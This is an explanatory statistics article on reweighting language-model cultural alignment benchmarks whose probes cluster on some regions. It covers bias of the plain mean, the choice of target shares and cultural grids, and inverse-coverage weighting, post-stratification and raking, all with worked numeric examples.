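# Correcting cultural alignment scores for uneven probe coverage: weighting, post-stratification and targeted generation

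## How uneven probe coverage distorts a cultural alignment score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are used in most countries, and researchers have built many tests of how well the models know local customs or share local values. In these tests, a researcher gives a model a long series of short questions or tasks, called probes, compares each answer with a reference for the relevant culture, and combines the comparisons into one number, called a cultural alignment score. A probe can concern knowledge (what do people in West Java eat for breakfast?) or values (is divorce justifiable?), and its writer may be a person or, often, another language model. The score measures how closely the model's answers match the reference, which may be a set of survey responses or a list of answers that local people have checked.

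A researcher can group cultural probes by region, by country, or by country and topic together. Each group is called a cell (a stratum in survey statistics), and coverage is the number or share of probes in each cell. Coverage is rarely even. If one cell holds most of the probes, the overall score mostly reflects that cell. The usual corrections come from survey statistics, where uneven samples of people are a well-known problem, but few studies have tried these corrections on cultural probes.

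### From answers to a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of probes that a model answers correctly. It suits knowledge tests such as *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,696 human-written and human-verified questions about 45 regions.

Questions about values have no correct answer, so tests of values often measure how far a model's answers are from what people believe. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) takes the difference between the models' answers and the ground truth for each country. India would be the best-aligned country on that figure alone, but the paper warns against relying only on it, because the models tend to converge on a global average. A country whose people hold average views will therefore seem well aligned even with a model that doesn't adjust its answers for that country. Another version of the distance score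 places models and countries on a two-dimensional map computed from survey responses. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the standard protocol for this version has only ten questions, in English.

The third common choice is a correlation. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) take the fraction of a population in favour of each of a range of topics from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They then ask a model to imagine surveying random people on the same topics, have a second model label each imagined reply as for or against, and compute the fraction in favour. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of fractions. It is high when the model puts the topics in the same order of popularity as the population does, even if the model's fractions are wrong.

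The correction for uneven coverage depends on which of these scores a researcher uses. Accuracy and mean distance are both averages over probes, so the arithmetic below applies to either, though a lower distance is better. A correlation is not an average over probes, so a researcher has to compute it within each cell and then average the cells. Uneven coverage is the biggest problem when each probe is about one culture. When a researcher instead compares the same answers with every country's survey results, each country has the same coverage, and any imbalance lies in the topics or the list of countries.

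### Why generated probes cluster on some cultures

A language model draws on its training text when it writes questions about customs around the world. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes most large training corpora as dominated by Western perspectives, English and a few other well-resourced languages. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) summarises an experiment, Culture-Gen, in which models generated text on eight topics. When the prompt named no culture, the output came closest to Western regions.

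*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) measured which cultures six models favoured when the prompt gave no hint about where the user lived. The models answered 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure, each with four valid answers from four of twelve cultures. After adjustment for how often each culture appeared among the options, the United Kingdom and the United States together accounted for about 35% of the choices, compared with 17% if the models had favoured no culture. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria accounted for 3% each, compared with an even share of 8%.

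A model that favours British and American answers when nothing steers it will presumably also favour British and American questions when asked to write a test set. This inference is plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly, because both had models choose answers rather than write probes. Each test builder therefore has to count how many questions the model generates for each culture.

### The bias of the plain mean

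In an invented example, a set of 1,000 probes, each scored right or wrong, covers four regions. A region's true score, μ_h, is the accuracy the model would reach on an unlimited supply of probes about that region. Its target share, W_h, is the weight it should have in the overall score. Here all four regions have equal target shares, which is one choice among several.

| Region | Probes (n_h) | Share of probes (n_h/n) | Target share (W_h) | True score (μ_h) | (n_h/n − W_h) × μ_h |
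|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.280 |
| B | 300 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.035 |
| C | 90 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.096 |
| D | 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.120 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | +0.099 |

The plain mean adds up the 1,000 results and divides by 1,000. Grouping the results by region changes nothing in the sum, so the plain mean equals the regional averages, each multiplied by its region's share of the probes. If the probes in each region are a fair sample of that region, the regional averages have the true scores as their expected values, and

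expected plain mean = Σ_h (n_h/n) × μ_h = 0.480 + 0.210 + 0.054 + 0.005 = 0.749.

The score that the researcher wanted is

target = Σ_h W_h × μ_h = 0.200 + 0.175 + 0.150 + 0.125 = 0.650.

Subtracting the target from the expected plain mean gives the bias:

bias = Σ_h (n_h/n − W_h) × μ_h = 0.099.

Adding more probes in the same proportions does not correct the score. The plain mean has a standard error of about 0.014 with 1,000 probes and would have one of about 0.001 with 100,000, but in both cases the estimates center on 0.749, which is the wrong value. The smaller standard error makes matters worse because it makes that value look more reliable.

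The bias is zero in two cases. When coverage matches the target, every bracket is zero. When the model scores the same in every cell, that score factors out of the sum, leaving the sum of the brackets, which is zero because both sets of shares add up to one. If all regions score within a point of each other, an evaluator can leave a lopsided probe set alone, at least for the overall score.

The bias can also be zero because the terms cancel. Under equal target shares, the bias equals the covariance between the number of probes and the true score across cells, divided by the mean number of probes per cell (in the example, 24.75 / 250 = 0.099). So the plain mean overstates alignment when the model does better in well-covered cells, understates it when the model does worse in them, and is about right when coverage and score are unrelated.

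We can estimate a rough upper limit on the bias even without good scores for the regions with few probes. The bias is at most half the sum of the absolute gaps between coverage and target, multiplied by the spread between the highest and lowest cell scores. In the example, the half-sum is 0.40 and the spread is 0.30, so the bias is at most 0.12.

The distortion can also change which model looks better. Suppose a second model scores 0.82, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 in regions A to D. Its expected plain mean is 0.750, just above the first model's 0.749. With equal shares, it scores 0.580 and the first model scores 0.650. In the plain mean, the second model's two-point lead in region A outweighs its deficits of ten points in C and twenty in D. A developer who tunes a model to raise the plain mean has almost no reason to work on region D, because raising the score there from 0.50 to 1.00 would add only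 half a point.

### Coverage and scores tend to move together

The bias need not be positive, but there is a reason to expect that it will be. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys studies of knowledge that appears rarely in training text and reports that performance degrades non-linearly as knowledge becomes rarer. In one case it describes, models rank holidays in the United States accurately but do much worse on culturally important events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. If a shortage of training text about those regions also leads a model to write few probes about them, the shortage lowers both coverage and scores in the same cells.

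*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) shows this pattern in a real benchmark, though its questions were written by people and cover facts in general. It tested 34 models on 9,045 questions that ask for lists of facts from Wikipedia tables. North America accounts for 78% of the questions. Every model family did worst on African and Asian content, yet those two continents barely affect the overall score. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran call for geographic rebalancing.

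Uneven coverage distorts the same benchmark's score less when the questions are grouped by topic. Travel is the easiest topic and Lifestyle the hardest, and each makes up only 5 to 6% of the set. Their small shares pull the overall score in opposite directions, so the errors at least partly offset each other. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the categories used to group the questions as well as on the questions themselves.

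The bias also depends on the kind of probe. Chiu and colleagues found that models did poorly on South America, whereas Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that South American content was among the content models answered best. The two studies asked different questions and tested different models, so a researcher estimating the bias should not apply a regional score from one benchmark to another.

### How skewed existing tests are

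MMLU is an English multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which developers often translate to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) worked with 200 annotators to label a sample of 2,850 questions, 50 per subject. At least three people reviewed each question, and the majority decided its label. They marked 792 questions (28%) as requiring cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge. Among the questions assigned to a single world region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. The culture labels were even more uneven, with 86.5% Western, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African.

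Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions and on the remaining 2,058, and compared both rankings with the one from the whole sample. Averaged over languages, the sensitive questions produced 5.7 rank changes and the rest produced 3.4. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sensitive subset is less than half the size of the other, so chance alone would change more ranks. The sensitive subset also consists mostly of humanities questions (55.8%, against 10.1% in the other subset), so some of the rank changes may reflect how good the models are at history or philosophy.

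SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, has a similar tilt. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that 362 of the questions, about 8%, concern the Global South. People wrote the questions in both SimpleQA and MMLU, and neither test was designed to measure cultural alignment. The counts therefore show how uneven coverage can be in widely used tests, but not how uneven it is when a language model writes the questions.

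*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest overview of tests that do aim at culture, and it classifies 105 benchmarks. Eighty define cultural groups by region, 61 by language, 8 by religion and 7 by ethnicity. (The paper gives region as 37.9% because it counts 80 out of 211 labels, and a benchmark can have several labels. As a share of benchmarks, region is 76%.) Social and political relations are covered in 59 benchmarks, food and drink in 19, and kinship in 5. The dominant view within a group is the target in 102 benchmarks, usually measured by accuracy, and only three are meant to capture the spread of views within a group.

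These figures count benchmarks rather than probes per country, but they suggest what happens when coverage is broken down further. Only six of the 105 benchmarks cover Singapore, and Wu and colleagues found that none of the six covers gender, socioeconomic status or ethnicity. Even if all the benchmarks were pooled, the cells combining Singapore with those social groups would be empty, and weighting cannot correct for missing probes.

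### Weights on people and weights on probes

Papers on cultural alignment often use "weighted" to describe something other than weighting probes. Rystrøm and colleagues, for example, define a country's position on a topic as the weighted fraction of respondents in favour, where the weights apply to people. A survey may interview 300 city dwellers and 100 villagers in a country where half the population lives in cities and half in villages. If 60% of the city dwellers and 40% of the villagers support a policy, the raw figure is 55%. Counting each villager three times as heavily as each city dweller restores the population's proportions and gives 50%.

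Respondent weights of this kind improve the reference that a researcher compares the model's answers with, but they don't change the number of probes about each country. A test builder could have perfect respondent weights for all four regions in the example and still report a score of 0.749.

The weights that can correct for uneven coverage are probe weights, which the researcher applies later, when averaging the marks. Under equal regional shares, the ten probes from region D together get a weight of 0.25, the same as the 600 from region A, and the expected score moves from 0.749 to 0.650. Each answer from D then counts for 2.5% of the total and each answer from A for about 0.04%, so one lucky guess in D shifts the result as much as sixty answers in A, which makes the score noisier.

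## Choosing the cells and the target shares

In the four-region example, the score fell from 0.749 to 0.650 because the researcher chose to count each region as a quarter of the total. The 1,000 probes provide no evidence for or against that choice. The right target shares depend on what the composite score, the single figure averaged over all cells, should describe. A ministry that wants to know how accurately a model answers questions about the world's cultures needs different target shares from a company that wants to know how often its customers will get wrong answers about local customs.

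| Target | A | B | C | D | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain mean, shares as covered) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.749 |
| Expected users | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.725 |
| Equal shares per region | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.650 |
| Population | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.640 |
| Equal shares per cultural cluster, if A and B form one cluster | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.617 |

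The model and its answers are the same in every row, but the scores under the four targets differ by up to eleven points, several times the plain mean's standard error of 0.014.

### The case for each target

Equal shares per country suit a claim about cultures as such, since a small nation's customs are as much a culture as a large one's. They also stop a developer from hiding failures on small countries. But the result then depends on political borders. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, for example, its people would have gone from one share to two.

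Population shares give every person equal weight. China and India together then account for more than a third of the total weight, and a model could fail on the fifty smallest countries with almost no effect on its score.

Weighting by user shares best reflects the harm that a particular product might do. In the example it gives 0.725, only 2.4 points below the plain mean, because the probes and the users both cluster in region A. The uncorrected score would be nearly adequate for a company with those users. But if the model answers badly about region D, people there may stop using it, and their leaving would raise a score weighted by current users. Using forecast user shares for a planned launch avoids some of this problem. Users also ask about cultures other than their own, so the share of requests about each region is a better basis than the share of users who live there.

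Giving each cultural cluster an equal share keeps a group of similar countries from dominating the score, but it has the drawback of requiring someone to define the clusters.

Equal shares per topic correct a different imbalance, in which some topics have more items than others, and they can be combined with any of the other targets. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Three of the questions are bundles of related items: 11 on the qualities that children should learn, 9 on unwelcome neighbours and 8 on the effects of immigration. The paper averages the items within each bundle and then gives all 101 questions the same weight. This reduces the three bundles' combined share of the score to 3%, from the 22% they would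 have had if every item were counted separately.

Equal shares per question still leave the topics uneven. Morality and Worldview has 24 of the 101 questions, and Religion and Science has 10. Giving each of the seven topics an equal share of 14% would increase the weight of Religion and Science. GPT-5.4 improved most on that topic when asked to predict how people in a given country would answer.

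### Two weights in the same survey file

For decades, survey researchers have had to choose between counting countries equally and counting people equally, and they often supply weights for both. The European Values Study, the European counterpart of the World Values Survey, does so in its trend file (GESIS, *EVS Trend File 1981-2017*, 2022). The equalising weight is 1000/n, where n is a country's sample size, so every country counts as 1,000 respondents. The population weight is proportional to a country's population divided by its sample size. GESIS says that researchers must apply the population weight when they analyse countries together, because small countries would otherwise count too much.

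The population weight and the equalising weight give very different results. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, each of Egypt's 1,200 respondents has a population weight of about 82,017, according to the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue entry *World Values Survey* (2023). IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists 1,000 respondents for Uruguay, each with a weight of 3,485. The weighted totals are 98.4 million people for Egypt and 3.5 million for Uruguay, so Egypt counts 28 times as much. Under the equalising weight, each Egyptian respondent counts as 0.83 and each Uruguayan as 1, so the two countries count equally.

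Using neither weight is usually a bad choice, because sample sizes then determine each country's share. *Weighting data in cross-national perspective* (Zieliński, 2015) gives the example of a 2006 survey with 1,263 respondents in Poland, 1,512 in the Czech Republic and 1,138 in Slovakia. Pooling the raw answers gives the Czechs 39% of the total and the Poles 32%, although Poland has almost four times as many people. Population weights raise Poland's share to 71% and reduce the Czech Republic's to 19%.

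Survey organisations don't agree on a default way to weight countries. The European Social Survey (2023) recommends that every analysis use a weight that includes population size. This doesn't affect comparisons between countries, because the population factor is the same for everyone in a country and cancels out of that country's average. AmericasBarometer (2025) typically gives each country equal weight in each year. ReStore, a British repository of teaching material on research methods, sensibly advises choosing the weight to suit the analysis.

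A researcher who wants a compromise between population shares and equal shares can make the shares proportional to the square root of population. Egypt then counts about five times as much as Uruguay. In the four-region example, the square-root rule gives a score of 0.644, which is between the scores from those two methods.

### English speakers as the target

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, show how much the choice of target can matter for a language model. They gave ten models the prompt "I live in" and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of 127 countries coming next. They repeated this with 955 variants of the prompt, averaged the results, and compared each country's probability with its share of the 127 countries' English speakers. They chose English speakers because the models were trained on English text.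 They note that earlier work on gender and race had assumed that every group should appear equally often.

Schwöbel and colleagues call a country erased when its target share is more than three times the model's probability. Of the 127 countries, 105 were not erased in any model, while five (Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda) were erased in all ten. The models, which range from GPT-2 to OpenLLaMA, are now old, so newer models may erase different countries, but the way the target affects the result does not depend on the models' age.

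The overall measure adds up, over the erased countries,

target share × log(target share / model probability).

The measure is zero when the model erases no country. For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, it is 0.46 against English-speaking populations. When Schwöbel and colleagues replaced that target with the frequency of each country's name in the model's training text, the measure fell to 0.08, although the model's probabilities had not changed. GPT-NeoX matches its training text fairly closely but the distribution of English speakers poorly, so whether it is biased depends on which standard the researcher chooses.

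Schwöbel and colleagues could include only countries with a published count of English speakers, and most of the gaps are in central Africa. A country without a count effectively gets a target share of zero, unintentionally. The counts are also often self-reported and mix very different levels of proficiency. A cruder target with complete data, such as total population, may be better than a well-chosen one that omits the countries with the thinnest coverage.

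### The objection that probes have no population

Survey weights relate respondents to a real population. Each Egyptian respondent represents about 82,000 people, any of whom an interviewer could in principle have reached. Probes written by a language model have no such population to represent. No register lists all possible questions about region D, nobody can calculate the chance that a given question would end up in the set, and the model can always write more. A sceptic can therefore argue that weighting probes uses the terms of survey statistics without the justification for them.

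A cell's target share doesn't depend on the probes. The researcher sets it according to what the score is for. The European Values Study has population counts for its countries but still offers two weights, because the counts don't determine whether a researcher should compare nations or people. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about erasure in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*. They argue that a practitioner who claims a system has erased something has to describe a better alternative and say which social or historical patterns make the actual output worse. They call this comparison "inherently normative". A composite score's target shares likewise depend on its declared purpose, and population figures are relevant only if that purpose is to count people equally.

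Comparative anthropology has long had a similar problem. *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables* names the supposed impossibility of unbiased sampling as one of four main objections to cross-cultural research. Anthropologists responded by building explicit lists of societies, which other researchers could criticise and reuse.

Part of the objection still holds, because a region's true score depends on the supply of possible probes, which depends on who writes them. If one generator produced easier questions about region D than another, D would have two true scores. Declaring target shares doesn't fix this. The researcher also has to specify the supply, for example by listing the topics and question formats it should contain. Even then, the actual probes may not represent that supply.

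A declared purpose is also easy to abuse. After seeing the results, a developer could choose user shares and report 0.725, while a critic could choose clusters and report 0.617, and both could give good reasons for their choice. The researcher should therefore fix the target before scoring any model.

### What each grid treats as a culture

The United Nations Statistics Division sorts countries and territories into five continental regions and about twenty subregions. The scheme is easy to use because nearly every country has exactly one place in it and population figures are easy to find, although Taiwan has no entry of its own. But the division created the groups for statistical convenience, and they are a poor guide to culture. For example, Western Asia includes Saudi Arabia, Israel, Turkey and Georgia, while the Kurds are split between Western and Southern Asia.

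The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used answers to the World Values Survey to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. The ten-question distance score described earlier is based on this map. Recent versions group the countries into eight clusters: Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, the English-speaking countries, Latin America, the Confucian countries, West and South Asia, and an African-Islamic cluster that includes Nigeria, Morocco and Iran.

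These clusters suit value probes better than continents do, but equal shares per cluster would give half the weight in the composite score to Europe and the English-speaking countries, which have about a seventh of the world's people. Four of the eight clusters cover those countries, while one covers most of Africa and the Middle East. The map also doesn't cover food or festivals, so there is no particular reason to organise a knowledge test around it.

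Survey coverage also limits the map. The World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024) covers 92 countries and territories, fewer than half the number of UN members. It also lists Northern Ireland and Great Britain separately, so if each entry had an equal share, the United Kingdom would get two shares.

The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample uses societies, not modern states, as its units. The anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures and ended with a sample of 186. Many entries describe a society as it was generations ago, and the list includes ancient peoples such as the Babylonians and the Romans, who can't be asked to check a test's answers. It also has no cell for present-day life in Lagos or São Paulo. Murdock and White's method of grouping related cultures before choosing cases is more useful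 for probes than the list itself.

The Outline of Cultural Materials is a subject classification with several hundred codes, which the Human Relations Area Files, a research organisation based at Yale, uses to index ethnographic texts paragraph by paragraph. With these codes, a test builder can see that a probe set has plenty of questions about food and none about inheritance or funerals. The codes don't identify a people, so they have to be crossed with a geographic grid. They also don't show how much each subject should count, and equal shares per code would give more weight to the subject areas that the indexers had divided most finely.

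None of the three geographic grids captures much variation within a unit. A country cell combines urban and rural people, majority and minority groups, and old and young people. Test builders sometimes use units smaller than a country, such as Northern Nigeria, one of the twelve cultures Arora and colleagues used, but most of the 105 benchmarks that Wu and colleagues reviewed define culture by region. If nine-tenths of the questions in an Indonesia cell concern Java, the country's score is biased toward Java, just as the plain mean is biased toward the cells with the most questions.

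### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many societies, and Francis Galton objected that some might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common ancestor. If twenty societies share a custom because they descend from one people, they provide closer to one independent observation than twenty. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

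*Mind the level*, a critique of two nation-level studies in psychology, plots countries' scores for environmental health and ecosystem vitality and finds that they cluster by region. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* explains that such clustering is misleading because two unrelated traits are more likely to correlate strongly if both spread between neighbours than if they change at random.

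A simple formula gives a sense of the scale. If k countries fall into groups of m, and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the average over countries is about as precise as an average over

k / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent countries. Fifty countries in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 50 / 3, or about 17, separate cases. With a correlation of zero they would count as fifty, and with a correlation of one they would count as ten.

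Most of the evidence for Galton's problem concerns people, but Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that model scores also cluster among related countries. They measured how much closer a model's answers came to a country's survey responses when the prompt named the country. The gains were small for Great Britain, Canada and the United States in all four models, while those for Egypt and Jordan were consistently among the largest. One would expect this pattern because related countries also share languages, and therefore training text.

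Similarity between countries is not a problem if the composite score describes only fifty named countries, because the researcher wants the average over those fifty. It becomes a problem when the researcher generalises to cultures that aren't on the list, or tries to explain the scores, for instance by showing that models do worse on poorer countries. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for links between countries. Their simulations suggest that the most common controls are too weak.

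Galton's problem also affects the choice of target shares. The European Values Study surveyed 36 of the 92 countries and territories in the joint file. If every country had an equal share, these 36 would make up 39% of the score, although they have about a tenth of the world's people and many are closely related culturally. Giving each cluster an equal share would prevent this, though the objections to the clusters themselves would still apply. Countries within a cluster would also still not be independent, so the researcher would have fewer independent cases than countries.

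### How fine to make the grid

A coarse cell can hide uneven coverage within it. Suppose a region consists of two countries, and a model scores 0.82 on the first and 0.70 on the second. If 500 of the region's 600 probes concern the first country, the regional average is 0.80. If the target shares are equal, it should be 0.76. Weighting only by region can't correct the 0.04 difference, because both countries are in the same cell.

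Splitting the region solves that problem, but each split leaves fewer probes per cell. If Region D's ten probes fell at random across ten topics, three or four topics would probably have none. A grid of 190 countries and ten topics has 1,900 cells, so a set of 1,000 probes would leave at least 900 empty. Cells with one or two probes are hardly better, since a single answer can change the cell's score by 0.5 or more.

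Finer cells also need finer target shares, which can be hard to find. Almost every country has population figures, but figures for its religious groups by age are often missing. For a grid of countries and topics, the researcher can usually set each cell's target by multiplying the country's share of the score by the topic's share. For example, a country with a share of 0.25 and a topic with a share of 0.10 give a cell target of 0.025. This assumes that each topic has the same relative weight in every country, a choice the researcher should state.

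The most useful splits are those along which scores probably differ and coverage is uneven. If a model does much worse on one country than on its neighbours, that country needs its own cell, even if this means writing more probes for it. Researchers can plan for such cells if they choose the grid before generating the probes. Otherwise, they may have to merge cells to get usable estimates, and lose some of the differences the grid was meant to show.

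## Computing the weights

After fixing the grid and the target shares, a researcher needs only the number of probes in each cell to compute the weights. A probe's inverse-coverage weight is its cell's target share divided by its cell's share of the probes:

w_h = W_h / (n_h/n).

In the four-region example with equal shares, region A should carry 0.25 of the score but has 0.60 of the probes, so each of its probes gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.60 = 0.42. The weights are 0.83 in region B, 2.78 in C and 25 in D. If y_i is the mark for probe i, the composite score is the weighted mean

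composite score = Σ_i w_i × y_i / Σ_i w_i.

The weights depend on the target. With the expected-user shares, for instance, a probe from D has a weight of 5 and one from A a weight of 0.83. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the score, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

The weights depend on coverage and target shares but not on the answers, so a researcher can compute them once and use them for every model. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which describes Meta's open-source software for weighting survey samples, lists this reuse as an advantage of weighting over other corrections.

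### From selection probabilities to weights

The formula comes from an estimator that the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, for samples in which some units have a better chance of inclusion than others. If a population has N units and unit i enters the sample with probability π_i, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the population mean is

(1/N) × Σ_i y_i / π_i, summed over the units in the sample.

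A unit with a probability of 0.01 enters one sample in a hundred, and when it does, its value is multiplied by 100, so on average it contributes its own value y_i. The same is true of every unit, so the estimate is right on average as long as no unit has a probability of zero.

To apply this to probes, suppose a catalogue contains 100,000 possible probes, 25,000 for each region. A test builder draws the 1,000 probes in the example from this catalogue, sampling at random within each region.

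| Region | Probes drawn | Selection probability | Inverse | Inverse / 100 | Total weight of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.0240 | 41.7 | 0.42 | 250 |
| B | 300 | 0.0120 | 83.3 | 0.83 | 250 |
| C | 90 | 0.0036 | 277.8 | 2.78 | 250 |
| D | 10 | 0.0004 | 2,500 | 25 | 250 |

Dividing the inverses by 100 makes the average weight 1 and gives the inverse-coverage weights. The size of the catalogue does not affect the result, because doubling it would double both every inverse and N. The weights depend only on each region's share of the catalogue, which is the target share.

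The algebra is short. If cell h has N_h of the N possible probes, the selection probability in that cell is n_h/N_h, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate becomes

(1/N) × Σ_h (N_h/n_h) × (sum of marks in cell h) = Σ_h (N_h/N) × ȳ_h = Σ_h W_h × ȳ_h,

where ȳ_h is the average mark in cell h. The last expression is the post-stratified mean. A researcher can therefore skip the individual weights, average the marks within each cell and then average the cells by target share. In the example, both routes have an expected value of 0.650.

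### Why the actual counts work better than the probabilities

The two routes agree because the catalogue example fixes the number of probes per region in advance. When a language model writes the probes, that number varies from run to run. If each of 1,000 probes has a 1% chance of being about region D, a run will have ten such probes on average, but about one run in twelve will have fifteen or more.

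If a run has 595, 300, 90 and 15 probes but keeps the weights of 0.42, 0.83, 2.78 and 25 that follow from the probabilities, a model that answers everything correctly gets a Horvitz–Thompson score of 1.12, which is impossible for an accuracy. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) explains that the estimator is highly variable because a few extra rare units inflate it even if every unit has the same value.

The Hájek estimator avoids impossible scores by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N. *Worth Weighting?* describes it as slightly biased but often closer to the truth overall. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) adds that it usually has the smaller variance. Lee (2026), in *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference*, points out that the two estimators give the same result when the weights add up to N.

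In the run with fifteen probes from D, a perfect model correctly gets a Hájek score of 1, but region D still carries 33% of the total weight rather than 25%. If the model's average in each region equals its true score there, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 0.711, the Hájek estimate is 0.633 and the post-stratified mean is 0.650, which is correct.

Post-stratification corrects this by using the actual counts. The weight in region D falls to 0.25 / 0.015 = 16.7, and each region's weighted share matches its target exactly. Post-stratification is the natural choice for probes because the researcher always knows the counts but rarely the probabilities.

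### What the weights assume about a cell

Horvitz and Thompson's result requires a random draw with known probabilities, which survey designers can often arrange. The American birth-cohort study that Lee uses as an example deliberately oversampled births to unmarried mothers at a ratio of three to one, so its designers could correct for the oversampling. Nobody draws generated probes at random from a catalogue with known probabilities.

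The post-stratified mean needs a weaker assumption, namely that the probes in a cell stand for that cell. More exactly, their average mark must have the cell's true score as its expected value. The remaining bias is

Σ_h W_h × (expected average in cell h − μ_h).

Suppose all ten probes for region D concern New Year celebrations, on which the model scores 0.70, while its true score for the region is 0.50. The post-stratified mean is then too high by 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. In the plain mean, the same ten probes cause an error of 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. The weights remove the 0.099 bias caused by uneven coverage, but they also make any fault in region D's probes count 25 times as much.

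### Raking when only the totals are known

Post-stratification needs a target share for every cell, but sometimes a researcher has targets only for regions and for topics, not for each combination. For example, a company may know from one set of logs how its requests divide between regions, and from another how they divide between topics. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, handles this case by adjusting the weights to match one set of totals at a time.

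A hypothetical set of 100 probes covers two regions, West and Rest, and two topics, food and family. West has 50 probes on food and 30 on family, and Rest has 5 on food and 15 on family. The researcher wants each region and each topic to carry half of the score, so the weighted total for each should be 50.

West has 80 probes and should have 50, and Rest has 20 and should also have 50, so the researcher multiplies both West cells by 50/80 and both Rest cells by 50/20. The regional totals are now right, but food has 43.75 and family 56.25. The researcher then multiplies the food cells by 50/43.75 and the family cells by 50/56.25, which corrects the topic totals and completes the first cycle. West now has 52.4 instead of 50, so the researcher starts again with the regions.

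| Step | West, food | West, family | Rest, food | Rest, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 50 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Regions scaled | 31.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Topics scaled (end of first cycle) | 35.7 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| End of second cycle | 34.7 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 34.4 |
| Limit | 34.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 34.5 |
| Weight per probe at the limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Starting with the topics would lead to the same limit, as *Consistent Segregation Metrics* (2025) notes for the algorithm in general. Each probe's weight is the limit for its cell divided by the number of probes in that cell.

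Many tables have totals of 50 in every row and column, including one with 25 in each cell. Raking produces the one with the same odds ratio as the original table. The original has 50/30 food probes per family probe in West and 5/15 in Rest, so its odds ratio is (50/30) / (5/15), or (50 × 15) / (30 × 5) = 5. Scaling a row or column multiplies the top and bottom of the last fraction by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. At the limit, (34.5 × 34.5) / (15.5 × 15.5) is still 5, apart from rounding. *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method* (2023) proves for two-by-two tables that keeping the odds ratio also gives the table closest to the original by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

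Staying close to the original makes sense in a survey of people. If young respondents in the sample are more often urban, young people in the population probably are too, so the analyst wants to keep that association. With generated probes, the odds ratio of 5 may only mean that the generator tends to write about Western food. Raking preserves this tendency and puts 34.5% of the weight on Western food.

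The choice between raking and post-stratification can affect the score. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on Western food, 0.70 on Western family life, 0.40 on food in the rest of the world and 0.60 on family life there. The plain mean is 0.770, the raked mean is 0.688, and the post-stratified mean, with 25% on each cell, is 0.650. The raked and post-stratified means would agree if the gap between food and family were the same in both regions, because the regional and topic totals would then determine the average. Post-stratification is therefore the better choice when every cell has enough probes and the researcher is willing to multiply the regional and topic shares to get cell targets. Raking is more useful when some cells have few probes, since in this example it gives the five probes on non-Western food a weight of 3.09 each instead of 5.

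Lee says that raking avoids the problem of empty cells, but this is true only of the calculation, which never divides by the number of probes in a single cell. Raking rescales the probes that exist, so only new probes can fill an empty cell. It can also distort the weights of the other cells. If the five probes on non-Western food were missing, the probes on non-Western family life would have to supply all 50 for Rest. That would use up the whole total for family, so the weight of the thirty probes on Western family life would shrink toward zero. If the target for Rest were 60, no weights could satisfy both totals and the procedure would never converge.

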